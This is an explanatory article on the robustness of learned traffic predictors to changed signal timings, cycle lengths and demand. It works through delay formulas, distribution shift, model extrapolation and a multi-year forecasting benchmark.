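# Robustness of learned traffic predictors to changed signal timings, cycle lengths and demand levels

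## Signal timing, demand and delay, and the models that predict them

A learned traffic predictor is a model, now usually a neural network, fitted to traffic data and used to estimate flow, speed, queue length, delay or travel time. Its robustness to changed signal timings, cycle lengths and demand levels is how accurate its estimates stay when the signals or traffic differ from those in the training data.

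The question of robustness comes up whenever a city considers a new signal plan. Suppose the signals along one street run on a 90-second cycle and the city is considering 120 seconds for the evening peak. It has a model that predicts the evening peak well, but all its years of detector records come from the 90-second plan. If engineers use the model to decide whether the longer cycle would help, they rely on it for conditions that its training data did not contain. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the model takes as input and on how delay responds to signal timing. Decades ago, traffic engineers worked out much of the relationship between timing and delay.

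### What a signal plan sets

Signal timing distributes right-of-way and green time among movements that compete for the same intersection, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Traffic Signal Timing & Operations Strategies*. A movement is a stream of vehicles from one approach to one exit, such as the left turn from the south. A phase is an interval during which a set of non-conflicting movements has the right of way, including the green, the yellow and a short all-red interval. A cycle is one complete run through the phases, and the cycle length, C, is its duration. *CoSyDelay* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on delay estimation, uses these definitions, which are close to universal.

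Under pretimed control, a plan fixes the cycle length and green times, and the controller may switch plans by time of day. Under actuated control, the controller extends or ends each green as detectors register vehicles, within a set minimum and maximum. The cycle length and green times are therefore not known in advance (Rouphail, Tarko and Li, *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*).

The effective green, g, is the time that traffic actually uses to cross. It is the displayed green minus the two or three seconds the first drivers in the queue need to react and accelerate, plus the two to four seconds of yellow during which some vehicles still cross. In practice, it is roughly equal to the displayed green, according to the glossary of the National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*. The green ratio λ is g/C.

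Lost time is the part of each cycle, at the changeover between phases, that no movement effectively uses. Much of the appeal of long cycles is that they reduce the share of time lost this way. If an intersection loses 8 seconds per cycle, a 60-second cycle leaves 87% of the time usable, a 90-second cycle 91% and a 120-second cycle 93%. However, longer cycles also mean a longer red for everyone who just missed the green.

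Saturation flow, s, is the rate at which a standing queue discharges during green. Xie and colleagues set it at 1,800 vehicles per hour per lane, or one vehicle every two seconds. *Signalized Intersection Analysis Methodology*, a guide from the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program, starts from 1,750 passenger cars per hour per lane for areas with fewer than 250,000 people and adjusts for lane width, heavy vehicles, parking and turning traffic. Capacity, c, is saturation flow multiplied by the green ratio.

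The flow ratio y is arriving traffic divided by saturation flow, and it does not depend on signal timing. The degree of saturation X is arriving traffic divided by capacity, so X equals y/λ. Demand and green time both change X, and the queue grows when X exceeds 1.

The *Signal Timing Manual* distinguishes demand, the number of users who want to pass, from volume, the number who get through, which is limited by capacity. A detector at the stop line counts volume. When the queue never clears, that count mostly reflects the capacity of the timing plan in force and gives little information about how many vehicles a longer green would have served.

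The last term, offset, is the time between the start of the cycle at a reference signal and the start of the cycle at another signal. Vehicles leave a signal in platoons, and the offset determines whether a platoon reaches the next signal on green or red.

### The delay formula

Delay is the travel time a vehicle loses compared with an unimpeded trip. The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference for calculating it, treats delay as the sum of uniform delay, incremental delay and delay from any queue already present when the analysis starts.

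The uniform part is the delay that would occur if vehicles arrived at perfectly even intervals:

d₁ = 0.5 C (1−λ)² / (1 − min(1,X) λ)

The uniform delay formula follows from counting vehicles. Consider a single lane with a cycle length C of 90 s, a green ratio λ of 0.5, a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour and a demand of 720 vehicles per hour. Capacity is then 900 vehicles per hour, and the ratio of demand to capacity, X, is 0.8. Vehicles arrive at 0.2 per second, so 9 are waiting after 45 seconds of red. On green, vehicles leave at 0.5 per second while others still arrive at 0.2, so the queue clears after 30 seconds. A plot of queue length against time is a triangle 9 vehicles high and 75 seconds wide, and its area is the total delay, 337.5 vehicle-seconds. Eighteen vehicles arrive per cycle, so the average delay is 18.75 seconds per vehicle. The formula gives the same result, 0.5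 × 90 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.4) = 18.75. Its min(1,X) term stops the denominator from shrinking further once demand exceeds capacity and the queue no longer clears within the cycle.

Real arrivals are uneven. Some cycles bring more vehicles than the green can serve, and the leftovers wait for another cycle. The incremental part covers this, and also any sustained excess of demand over capacity:

d₂ = 900T [ (X−1) + √( (X−1)² + 8kIX/(cT) ) ]

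T is the length of the analysis period in hours, usually 0.25, and c is the capacity in vehicles per hour. The factor 900 includes the conversion from hours to seconds. The factor k reflects the type of control. *Modifying Progression Adjustment Factor and Upstream Filtering Adjustment Factor at Signalized Intersections* (Wu, 2014) gives it a range of 0.04 to 0.50, with 0.50 for pretimed signals. The factor I accounts for a signal upstream, which evens out the number of vehicles arriving per cycle. It is 1 for an isolated intersection and falls as the upstream signal gets busier. The formula in the NCHRP guide gives a value of about 0.50 when the upstream movements run at a degree of saturation of 0.8.

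For the same lane, with T = 0.25, k = 0.5 and I = 1, the fraction under the root is 3.2/225 = 0.0142. The root of 0.04 + 0.0142 is 0.2329. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.0329, and multiplying by 225 gives 7.4 seconds. Total delay is 18.75 + 7.4, or about 26 seconds per vehicle, which is level of service C on the manual's scale from A to F.

The older formula that most of this descends from is Webster's, published in 1958. With q for arrivals per second, it reads:

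d = C(1−λ)² / (2(1−λX)) + X² / (2q(1−X)) − 0.65 (C/q²)^(1/3) X^(2+5λ)

The first term is the uniform delay again. The second treats arrivals as random, and the third is a correction that Webster fitted to simulations, typically about a tenth of the other two. For the example lane the terms are 18.75, 8.0 and 3.1, so Webster's estimate is 23.6 seconds. When X is well below 1, the Highway Capacity Manual's incremental term simplifies to 3600kIX/(c(1−X)), and with k = 0.5 and I = 1 this is exactly Webster's second term. As the lane approaches capacity, Webster's term goes to infinity, while the manual's stays finite.

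Rouphail and colleagues reproduce Ohno's 1978 comparison of several delay formulas with a numerical solution of the same queueing problem. For a signal almost identical to the example (a 90-second cycle with 46 seconds of green), Webster's formula was off by at most 8% at flow ratios up to 0.5. With a 30-second cycle, the largest error was 21%. So even a formula with the right variables loses accuracy when one of them changes, and Ohno's benchmark shared the basic assumptions of Webster's formula, random arrivals and a constant discharge rate.

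The formula also shows how a signal plan can affect delay for the same traffic. The table varies the example one input at a time. For arrivals in platoons, the manual multiplies uniform delay by a progression factor that depends on the share of vehicles arriving on green. NCHRP divides that share by the green ratio to get a platoon ratio, where 1.33 is favourable and 0.67 is unfavourable. All cases keep I at 1 so that they are comparable.

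| Case | X | Uniform delay (s) | Incremental delay (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: C = 90 s, λ = 0.5, 720 vehicles/h | 0.80 | 18.8 | 7.4 | 26.1 |
| Cycle of 120 s, same green ratio | 0.80 | 25.0 | 7.4 | 32.4 |
| Platoons arrive mostly on green | 0.80 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 19.2 |
| Platoons arrive mostly on red | 0.80 | 25.8 | 7.4 | 33.2 |
| Demand 10% higher | 0.88 | 20.1 | 12.0 | 32.1 |
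| Green ratio cut to 0.45 | 0.89 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

Cutting green time by 4.5 seconds raises delay by 40%. A different offset can change delay by 14 seconds with the same demand, cycle length and green time. This fits field observations from 1967, summarised by Rouphail and colleagues, in which the offset strongly affected the uniform part of delay but did not appear to affect the overflow part. The last two rows have nearly the same degree of saturation, but their delays differ by more than four seconds. A predictor that receives only traffic volumes cannot distinguish most of these cases.

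### Three kinds of learned predictor

If formulas exist, why learn a model at all? The formulas describe one approach at a time and assume steady arrivals. Xie and colleagues note that their simplifying assumptions and fixed forms can make them inaccurate in complex, time-varying traffic, while learned models fit such traffic better but come with no guarantee of obeying basic principles of delay. (Their own answer is to learn an explicit delay equation.)

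Microsimulation is a more detailed alternative to a formula. It moves each vehicle separately, step by step, using rules for following the car ahead and changing lanes. Engineers then compute queues and delays from the simulated trajectories. SUMO is a widely used open-source microsimulation program. Microsimulation can model queues that spill back from one intersection into another, but it is slow for comparing thousands of signal plans.

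Many of the learned models are graph neural networks, which represent a road network as nodes joined by links. A node may be a sensor, a lane or an intersection. Each node holds a list of numbers, which the model repeatedly updates by combining the node's own state with a summary of its neighbours' states (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). After k rounds, a node has information from up to k links away. A model's inputs, rather than its architecture, determine whether it can evaluate a signal plan, and the models fall into three kinds according to their inputs.

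A forecaster predicts future traffic from recent measurements. *Neural Architecture Search for Traffic Prediction* (Vu, Yang and Pazzi, 2026) defines the standard task as predicting the next H readings from every sensor given the last T. T and H are usually both 12, at five-minute intervals, so one hour of data yields a forecast for the next. The readings are speeds, flows or the share of time a detector is occupied. Two common benchmark datasets cover 207 sensors on Los Angeles highways and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a typical recent model, from *Graph-Conditioned Mixture of Graph Neural Network Experts for Traffic Forecasting* (2026), the only time-varying inputs are the traffic measurement and the time of day. Route guidance and congestion management use forecasters, and Vu and colleagues also list signal control as an application. But such a model has no input for a new cycle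 length, and much of this work uses highway data, which hardly involve traffic signals.

A surrogate model takes demand and control settings and quickly predicts what a simulator would output. *InterTwin* (2021), an early example for single intersections, takes six minutes of detector data in five-second steps, together with the signal timing, and predicts the distribution of waiting times. Researchers at the University of Florida trained it on a million simulated examples, because real datasets contain only the signal plans in current use. Detector readings near a signal already depend on its timing, so the researchers reconstructed the inflow far enough upstream that neither the queue nor the plan had affected it, then ran the same inflow through SUMO under many altered plans. The trained model was four to five orders of magnitude faster than microsimulation on a 32-core machine.

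A later model, *MTDT* (2024), estimates several measures at once for an intersection, again with the signal timing plan among its inputs. *TGDT* (Yousefzadeh, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) models a corridor of eight intersections on State Road 436 in Florida. Its inputs include five-minute inflows, turning ratios, driving behaviour, cycle length, offset and the maximum green of each phase. It predicts travel time along the corridor in both directions, and the maximum queue and waiting time for each phase. It evaluates 1,000 scenarios in under a minute, while microsimulation takes more than an hour on 100 processors.

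The main reason to build a surrogate is speed, because the number of combinations to simulate grows quickly. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) gives the same reason for its study of road blockages, where locations, durations, demand levels and random seeds all vary. The model in *Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* (2026) takes an assignment of vehicles to routes as its control setting instead of a signal plan. All these surrogates are trained and tested on simulated data, so they can at best match the simulator, and how well the simulator matches real traffic is a separate question.

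An action-conditioned model works on a shorter time scale, predicting the next traffic state from the current state and the signal phase about to be shown. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) presents one for networks of intersections. Its inputs are a short history of measured queues, waiting times, vehicle counts, speeds and occupancy, plus known incidents and a candidate phase for each intersection. Its outputs include the queues and waiting times one control step later. By feeding each prediction back in as the next input, the controller can test whole sequences of phases on the model. It applies only the first phase of the best sequence, then takes new measurements and plans again.

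Such a model does not need the cycle length as an input, because the chosen phases determine the cycle. It does need training data in which different phases followed similar traffic states. Nguyen and colleagues note that graph-based forecasters, by contrast, predict from past observations without conditioning on candidate signal actions.

### Measures of error

Studies of all three kinds report mostly the same metrics. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, in the units of the prediction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value, which helps when sensors record very different volumes. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the true values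 from their mean, so it is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean.

If two true delays are 20 and 60 seconds and the predictions are 22 and 50, the MAE is 6 seconds, the RMSE 7.2 seconds, the MAPE 13% and R² 0.87. The choice of metric matters more for delay than for most quantities because delay varies so much with congestion. A five-second error is 50% of a ten-second delay but 10% of a fifty-second one, so MAPE weights light traffic heavily, while RMSE mostly reflects the congested cases. R² also depends on the spread of the test data, so the same errors give a higher score on a test set that mixes quiet nights with rush hours than on rush hours alone.

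MAPE is also undefined when the true value is zero. *STGAtt* (2025), a forecasting paper, excludes these readings from its evaluation on the grounds that zero flow often means a road closure or a system error. This is sensible for measuring accuracy in normal traffic, but it also removes some of the moments when the network really had changed.

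## What counts as outside the training data

Each of these error measures is an average over a test set, which researchers usually draw from the same period and signal plans as the training data. A low error is then evidence that the model is accurate for similar traffic. Its accuracy under a new plan depends on how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

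Take a model that predicts delay from volume, cycle length and green ratio. Its training data have a joint distribution, p(inputs, delay), which describes how often each combination of volume, timing and delay occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution and the one in use. The joint distribution is a product of two factors:

p(inputs, delay) = p(inputs) × p(delay | inputs)

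The factor p(inputs) describes which volumes and timings occur, and how often. The factor p(delay | inputs) describes the delays that go with a given volume and timing. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard names for changes in these factors. Covariate shift is a change in p(inputs) alone, and concept shift is a change in p(delay | inputs) alone. In practice both factors can change at once.

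Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, apply the terms covariate shift and concept shift to traffic. Covariate shift can occur when volumes change and the number of vehicles in each lane drifts away from the numbers in training. Concept shift occurs when the same momentary observation of an intersection is followed by different traffic over the next few minutes than in training. They treat covariate shift as a shortage of data, which can be fixed by collecting more where that is possible. Under concept shift, more of the old data would not help, because those data describe a relation that no longer holds.

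The same change can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on the model's inputs. Suppose a city cuts a green ratio from 0.5 to 0.4. This is a covariate shift for a model that takes the green ratio as an input, because that input has a new value but the physical relationship between timing and delay is unchanged. If the model receives only volumes, the cut is a concept shift, because the same input of 720 vehicles per hour now goes with a different delay.

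The distinction also has a gap, described by Chen and Xia (2026) in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Concept shift is usually measured as the average difference between the old relation and the new one at the same inputs. If no cycle in the training data exceeded 120 seconds, those data don't define a delay at 150 seconds, so the difference there can take any value. Chen and Xia instead pair each new input with nearby training inputs, using a method called entropic optimal transport. Covariate shift is then essentially the average distance between paired inputs, and concept shift is essentially the average difference between their outcomes. The error on new data is at most the error on training data plus a multiple of each shift, where the multiples depend on how steeply the model and the error measure can change.

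This makes both shifts measurable, but near capacity, where delay rises steeply, the paired measure cannot separate a steep relation from a changed one if the training and new data do not overlap. Suppose every training case had 720 vehicles per hour on the lane from the earlier example and every new case had 900, with the same timing. The delay formula gives 26.1 and 52.5 seconds, so the measured concept shift would be 26.4 seconds, even though the same formula produced both delays.

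### Out of range, newly combined or thinly covered

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways. Suppose the training data for one lane covers cycle lengths of 60 to 120 seconds, green ratios of 0.35 to 0.55 and volumes of 300 to 850 vehicles per hour, and all the short cycles come from quiet periods.

| Query | X | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| C = 150 s, λ = 0.50, 720 vehicles/h | 0.80 | Cycle length beyond the range |
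| C = 60 s, λ = 0.38, 800 vehicles/h | 1.17 | Each value in range, but the combination is new |
| C = 110 s, λ = 0.50, 840 vehicles/h | 0.93 | In range, but only a handful of similar cases |

The 150-second cycle is easy to catch by comparing it with the longest cycle in the training data. New combinations of timings and demand are harder to notice, and they are common in traffic data because engineers and controllers choose timings to suit demand. *Variability Analysis of Isolated Intersections Through Case Study* (2022) averaged the cycle lengths in use at two real intersections between 8 am and 9 pm. Cycles were longest on weekdays, shorter on Saturdays and shortest on Sundays. Data from such a site would contain many long cycles with heavy traffic and short cycles with light traffic, but few cases of the reverse. An engineer considering a shorter cycle for the peak needs to know about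 short cycles with heavy traffic.

Checking each input against its own range does not solve this. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 114 tables in which a small program computes the outcome from the inputs. In one test, they sorted the rows by outcome, trained models on the lower 80% and tested them on the rest. In their main group of tables, every basic input was within its training range in 82.3% of the test rows, but the true outcome was higher than any in training in 96.2% of them. The programs are arithmetic word problems unrelated to traffic, but delay behaves in the same way. A fairly high volume and a fairly low green ratio can together overload a lane, even if neither is unusual by itself.

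Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that missing combinations can mislead a neural network even when the true relation is a straight line. They define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, the region where training examples can occur. They proved that a very wide two-layer network recovers a linear relation everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin of the input space. In their experiments, errors were small when the data met this condition and much larger when some inputs had only one sign or when one input never varied. Cycle length never varies in the city whose detector records all come from a 90-second plan, so adding it as an input column would not help, since every row would contain the same number.

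Thin coverage differs from the other cases because some relevant data exist, but the rare conditions have little effect on the average error. If a test set has 1,000 intervals, 20 of them near capacity with errors of 25 seconds and the other 980 with errors of 2 seconds, the MAE is about 2.5 seconds. That looks excellent but hides the large errors near capacity, where accuracy matters most to whoever is choosing the plan. Reporting the error separately for bands of X would reveal them.

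### Why demand and green time have to be judged together

In the delay formula, traffic volumes and signal timings both act through X, the volume-to-capacity ratio, so a model's ability to cope with new volumes is hard to assess separately from its ability to cope with new timings.

In the example lane, with 720 vehicles per hour, a 90-second cycle and λ = 0.5, capacity is 900, X is 0.8 and delay is about 26 seconds. If λ drops to 0.4 and demand stays the same, each cycle loses 9 seconds of green, capacity falls to 720 and X rises to 1.0. Uniform delay becomes 0.5 × 90 × 0.36 / 0.6 = 27.0 seconds, and incremental delay becomes 225 × √(4/180) = 33.5 seconds. The total is about 60 seconds, more than double the original delay.

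Any check based only on traffic volumes would miss this. Taschin and colleagues, for example, measure the distance between traffic scenarios by comparing their vehicle volume distributions. This is reasonable for them because they study controllers that choose the timings themselves. For a predictor, however, the same measure would give a distance of zero between the two plans.

Cycle length also affects X, through lost time. With two equal phases and the 8 seconds of lost time assumed earlier, the green ratio is 0.433 for a 60-second cycle, 0.456 for 90 seconds and 0.467 for 120 seconds. At 720 vehicles per hour, X is 0.92, 0.88 and 0.86 respectively. So if a model was trained only on 90-second cycles and the cycle gets shorter, both C and how close the lane is to capacity change.

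As the earlier table showed, X alone does not determine delay. Reaching X = 1.0 by raising demand to 900 vehicles per hour gives a delay of 52.5 seconds instead of 60.5. Judging whether a query resembles the training data therefore requires the flow ratio, the green ratio and the cycle length. It is especially important to check whether the training data included cases at or above X = 1.

### What different models return beyond their data

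Suppose a model learns from cases with X up to 0.8, all with C = 90 s and λ = 0.5, and an engineer then uses it for heavier traffic. The table compares the delay formula with three idealised models. The straight line continues the trend between X = 0.7 and 0.8. The cubic passes through the formula's values at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

| X | Vehicles/h | Formula (s) | Tree model (s) | Straight line (s) | Cubic (s) |
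|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 630 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 0.8 | 720 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 0.9 | 810 | 34.2 | 26.1 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| 1.0 | 900 | 52.5 | 26.1 | 34.8 | 42.4 |
| 1.1 | 990 | 83.7 | 26.1 | 39.1 | 55.8 |

A regression tree divides the inputs at a series of thresholds and predicts one constant value in each region. A random forest averages many such trees. Its prediction is therefore a weighted average of outcomes in the training data and cannot fall outside their range, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out. Beyond the last data point, the prediction stays close to the outcome of the nearest training samples, according to *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020). In the example, the forest would predict about 26 seconds there, however many vehicles arrive. An engineer using the forest would conclude that the lane could absorb 270 more vehicles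 per hour without increasing that time.

Most neural networks continue a trend instead. Their most common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and beyond the data only the outermost pieces remain. Xu and colleagues proved for wide two-layer networks that predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In experiments with a range of depths and widths, a straight line fitted to the predictions just outside the training range had an R² above 0.99 every time. The exact slope depends on the fit. If the network learned the formula's slope exactly at X = 0.8, it would predict about 43 seconds at X = 1.1 instead of 39, but both figures are about half the true value.

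Networks with other activation functions fail differently. In the same paper, networks using tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off, extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh curve and the training range was wide enough. Networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function correctly with two layers but not with four.

More data of the same kind mostly improves accuracy inside the range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with small ReLU networks. More training points reduced the error almost tenfold by improving where the linear pieces met, but the outermost pieces still continued indefinitely as straight lines. The network also processes familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same way, so its output doesn't show the user when an input is unfamiliar.

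Newer pretrained models allow some extrapolation, but with a considerable loss of accuracy. TabPFN is a network that learns from large numbers of synthetic tables and then predicts from the rows of a new table without further training. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that forecasts from its second version stay within or close to the range of outcomes it has been given. The paper attributes this to pretraining, in which the values to be predicted nearly always come from the same range as the examples. On the high-outcome test by Cheng and colleagues, that version had a median R² of −1.34, which is worse than predicting the test average. Version 2.5 had a median of 0.76, the only positive one among nine methods given the same small samples, compared with 0.999 on ordinary test rows.

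A careful test on ordinary data could hardly have revealed the problem. Between X = 0.7 and 0.8, the straight line in the table differs from the formula by less than 0.3 seconds, and real delays vary far more than that from one cycle to the next. At X = 1.1 the gap is 45 seconds. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states more generally that infinitely many processes can agree to any chosen tolerance on a finite training window and disagree arbitrarily outside it. When noise is large enough, no test inside the window can tell them apart. A model's predictions beyond the data come from assumptions built into it, which may not suit traffic.

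Extrapolation can work surprisingly well with suitable assumptions. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models of five physical systems on one side of a phase transition, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, and tested them on the other side. On four of the systems, a standard neural network had an average error of 23 to 40% of the standard deviation of the true values, while polynomials and kernel methods, which fit smooth curves of a fixed type, had errors of 0 to 12%. The exception was a layer of fluid heated from below. The true values on the test side hardly depended on the heating, so a tanh network whose predictions levelled off happened to have the lowest error, at 10% against 11 to 16% for the other methods. However, it misplaced the onset of convection by 11%, against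 2 to 5% for the others.

Crossing X = 1 resembles a phase transition in that a queue that used to clear starts to grow. But Wei and colleagues chose quantities that vary smoothly across the transition, and a low-order polynomial approximates most of them well. Delay, in contrast, steepens sharply near capacity. Even with perfect data, the cubic in the table underestimates delay by 28 seconds at X = 1.1. It is more accurate than the straight line but far from accurate enough to choose a signal plan.

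### When a queue reaches the next intersection

In the cases so far, the same formula applied, and the models failed because they had not learned its shape. Heavy traffic can also change the formula itself.

The delay formula counts the vehicles in a queue but gives them no length. On a real street, the queue may reach back to the previous intersection. The *Signal Timing Manual* from the National Academies Press calls this "approach spillback". The queue fills the link, so vehicles upstream cannot enter it even when their signal is green. Some authors call this a "de facto red".

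In the example with X = 1.1, the lane receives 990 vehicles per hour and can serve 900, so each 90-second cycle leaves about 2 more vehicles behind. Another 12 gather during each red. A 200-metre block has room for 28 stopped vehicles at 7 metres each, so the queue would fill it after about seven cycles, or ten minutes. *Point queue models* (2014) simulated a larger case of two queues in a row, with room for 200 vehicles in the downstream one. That queue began to form after about 0.2 hours and was full after 0.55 hours, when traffic backed up into the queue behind it. It had not cleared after two hours.

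When a queue from the next signal downstream keeps vehicles from leaving an intersection, this is a concept shift for a model of the upstream intersection. Volume, green ratio and cycle length are the same as on other days, but delay now depends on the signal one block away. A longer green upstream, which would normally cut delay, has little effect. The manual warns that simple timing adjustments there are likely to be ineffective if the downstream problem isn't understood. If the queue extends into the intersection, it also holds up crossing traffic, and in *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* (2026), it stops trams from crossing on schedule.

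A timing change can cause blocking even when X is well below 1. With a 120-second cycle and the same green ratio, the example lane's red lasts 60 seconds instead of 45, so its queue grows from 9 vehicles to 12. If the entrance to a left-turn lane is 10 vehicles back, drivers turning left now get stuck behind the through traffic, and some of their green goes unused. Saturation flow can also fall. In *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions*, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) found that an approach does not sustain its discharge rate through a long green when turning vehicles cannot reach their lane. The formula's constant 1,800 vehicles per hour is then too high, especially for longer cycles.

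A learned model can represent these effects only if its inputs describe the space available and the queues nearby, and many models lack such inputs. Xie and colleagues use flow ratio, green ratio and cycle length in their delay equations, and state that these inputs leave out lane storage, blocking in shared lanes and interactions between queues.

### Counting intervals and analysis periods

Changed signal timings can also disturb the measurements when the traffic itself has not changed. Detector archives commonly store one count every five minutes. *Estimating multi-year 24/7 origin-destination demand using high-granular multi-source traffic data* (2019), for example, describes California's freeway system as supplying 288 values per day. Five minutes contain exactly two 150-second cycles but one and a half 200-second cycles, so with the longer cycle, successive counts can include different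 amounts of green time.

At a stop-line detector on a city street with steady arrivals of 720 vehicles per hour and a green ratio of 0.5, a 150-second cycle lets 30 vehicles cross during each green, and every five-minute count is 60. With a 200-second cycle, 40 vehicles cross during each green. If counting starts at the beginning of a green, the first interval contains two greens and the next only one, so the counts alternate between 80 and 40. These counts convert to hourly rates of 960 and 480 vehicles, although demand stays at 720. The size of the swing depends on where in the cycle counting starts. A 90-second cycle also produces a swing, but a smaller one, with counts of 69, 57 and 54 in turn.

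A forecaster trained under the 150-second plan would treat these swings as real changes in traffic. Its error would also rise even if congestion stayed the same, because a forecast of the correct average, 60, would be off by 20 vehicles every time. Counting over ten minutes would remove the effect in this case, because ten minutes holds exactly four of the shorter cycles or three of the longer ones.

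The length of the analysis period also affects delay, but mainly once queues grow. FHWA observes that delay then depends on how long the data are collected. In the formula, lengthening the period T from 15 minutes to an hour raises delay only from 26.1 to 26.6 seconds at X = 0.8, but from 84 to 222 seconds at X = 1.1, because the excess vehicles accumulate for four times as long. Two datasets with different analysis periods can therefore have similar delays in light traffic but very different delays for the same overload, and a model trained on one would appear to fail on the other.

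### A forecaster that does not receive the signal plan

The hardest case is the standard forecaster, which receives only recent readings and the time of day. It learned how past readings relate to future ones under the old signal plan. Retiming the signals changes that relation, but the model's inputs don't include the signal plan.

The cut in green time from 0.5 to 0.4 may be barely visible in detector data. The lane serves 720 vehicles per hour both before the cut, with capacity to spare, and after it, at full capacity. A stop-line detector therefore measures practically the same flow in both periods when averaged over whole cycles, although average delay rises from 26 to 60 seconds. If demand later rises to 800, the detector will still measure 720, whereas it would have measured 800 under the old plan.

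Training on data from both plans does not help if nothing in the model's input identifies which plan was running. If each plan supplies half the data, the prediction that minimizes squared error at 720 vehicles per hour is the average of the two delays, about 43 seconds, which is wrong under either plan. In many cities, the time of day partly identifies the plan, because pretimed plans switch at fixed hours and a model can learn to associate 5 p.m. with a particular pattern. That association no longer holds once the city changes the plan that runs at 5 p.m.

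Once the new signal plan has been running for an hour, speed and occupancy readings may reflect it, and the forecasts may partly recover. They may also develop a new error, because a queue caused by less green time can look much like one caused by more traffic, and the forecaster would then predict that it will fade when the rush hour usually ends. A forecast made the evening before the change is the same for the old plan and the new one, because the inputs are identical.

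## Network forecasters tested on later years

Detector archives seldom record when a city retimed its signals, but many span several years, and traffic changes in that time. Training a forecaster on one year and testing it on the next therefore shows how well it predicts after real changes in conditions. In the largest study of this kind, most modern forecasters lost much of their accuracy within a year, while an older, simpler one lost almost none.

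### The same sensors a year later

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, used four standard Californian datasets, PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08, which contain five-minute vehicle counts from 358, 307, 883 and 170 sensors respectively. The usual test set is the last fifth of each dataset, right after the training and validation data. For PEMS04, training and validation data run from 1 January to 16 February 2018, and test data from 17 to 28 February. The researchers added a second test with the same sensors and dates in 2019, which keeps the season constant. They also trained models on New York traffic speeds from spring 2019 and tested them on 2020, 2021 and 2022. Every model predicted the next hour from the previous one.

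Most of the thirteen models combine information from different sensors, and many learn which sensors to combine. *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, MTGNN, which fits a short list of numbers, called an embedding, to each sensor. It then computes a link strength for each pair of sensors from their embeddings and keeps only the strongest links. After training, this graph stays the same regardless of traffic conditions. STAEformer also uses sensor embeddings, but inside an attention mechanism and without building an explicit graph. Only the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design from the 1990s, doesn't combine information across sensors; here it uses only each sensor's own recent readings.

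The table gives the mean absolute error, in vehicles per five minutes for California and in units of speed for New York.

| Model | PEMS03, 2018 → 2019 | PEMS04, 2018 → 2019 | New York, 2019 → 2020 / 2021 / 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 14.37 → 16.14 | 18.53 → 33.16 | 4.77 → 6.79 / 7.41 / 5.99 |
| TrendGCN | 14.69 → 16.33 | 18.91 → 38.15 | 4.72 → 6.43 / 7.11 / 6.06 |
| AGCRN | 15.41 → 18.87 | 19.24 → 45.64 | 4.89 → 7.01 / 7.84 / 6.97 |
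| MTGNN | 15.26 → 18.88 | 19.93 → 48.08 | 4.72 → 6.54 / 8.15 / 6.67 |
| STAEformer | 14.53 → 16.83 | 18.53 → 35.07 | 4.70 → 6.15 / 7.16 / 6.02 |
| LSTM | 16.24 → 16.50 | 23.42 → 24.26 | 5.19 → 4.50 / 6.07 / 5.54 |

On PEMS04, Graph WaveNet's error rose by 79% between the ordinary 2018 test and the 2019 test, and the errors of AGCRN and MTGNN more than doubled. The error of the worst of the thirteen models rose from 19.75 to 53.18. The LSTM had the largest error in 2018 but the smallest in 2019, because its error rose by only 4%.

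The decline varied a lot between datasets. On PEMS03 it was mild, and Graph WaveNet stayed slightly ahead of the LSTM. On PEMS07 the errors of the five other models in the table rose from about 19–22 to 34–56, and on PEMS08 from about 13–15 to 31–49. One of these figures is doubtful because STAEformer's results for PEMS07 in 2018 repeat its results for PEMS04 in 2019 on all three error measures, which looks like a copying mistake. Each Californian comparison covers a single stretch of 12 to 25 days per year, so roadworks or a local event could have influenced it.

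### Changed roads or changed sensors

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to changed relations between places. If a new road diverts traffic, counts at two sensors may stop rising together, and a graph learned earlier then gives the model misleading information. The LSTM's steady accuracy supports this explanation, since it uses no such relations. They also compared two statistics within and between years. Dynamic time warping, which measures how much two curves differ after the best alignment in time, gave similar results in both cases, so daily patterns at individual sensors had changed little. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between neighbouring sensors, changed more, though only slightly on PEMS03, where the models did best.

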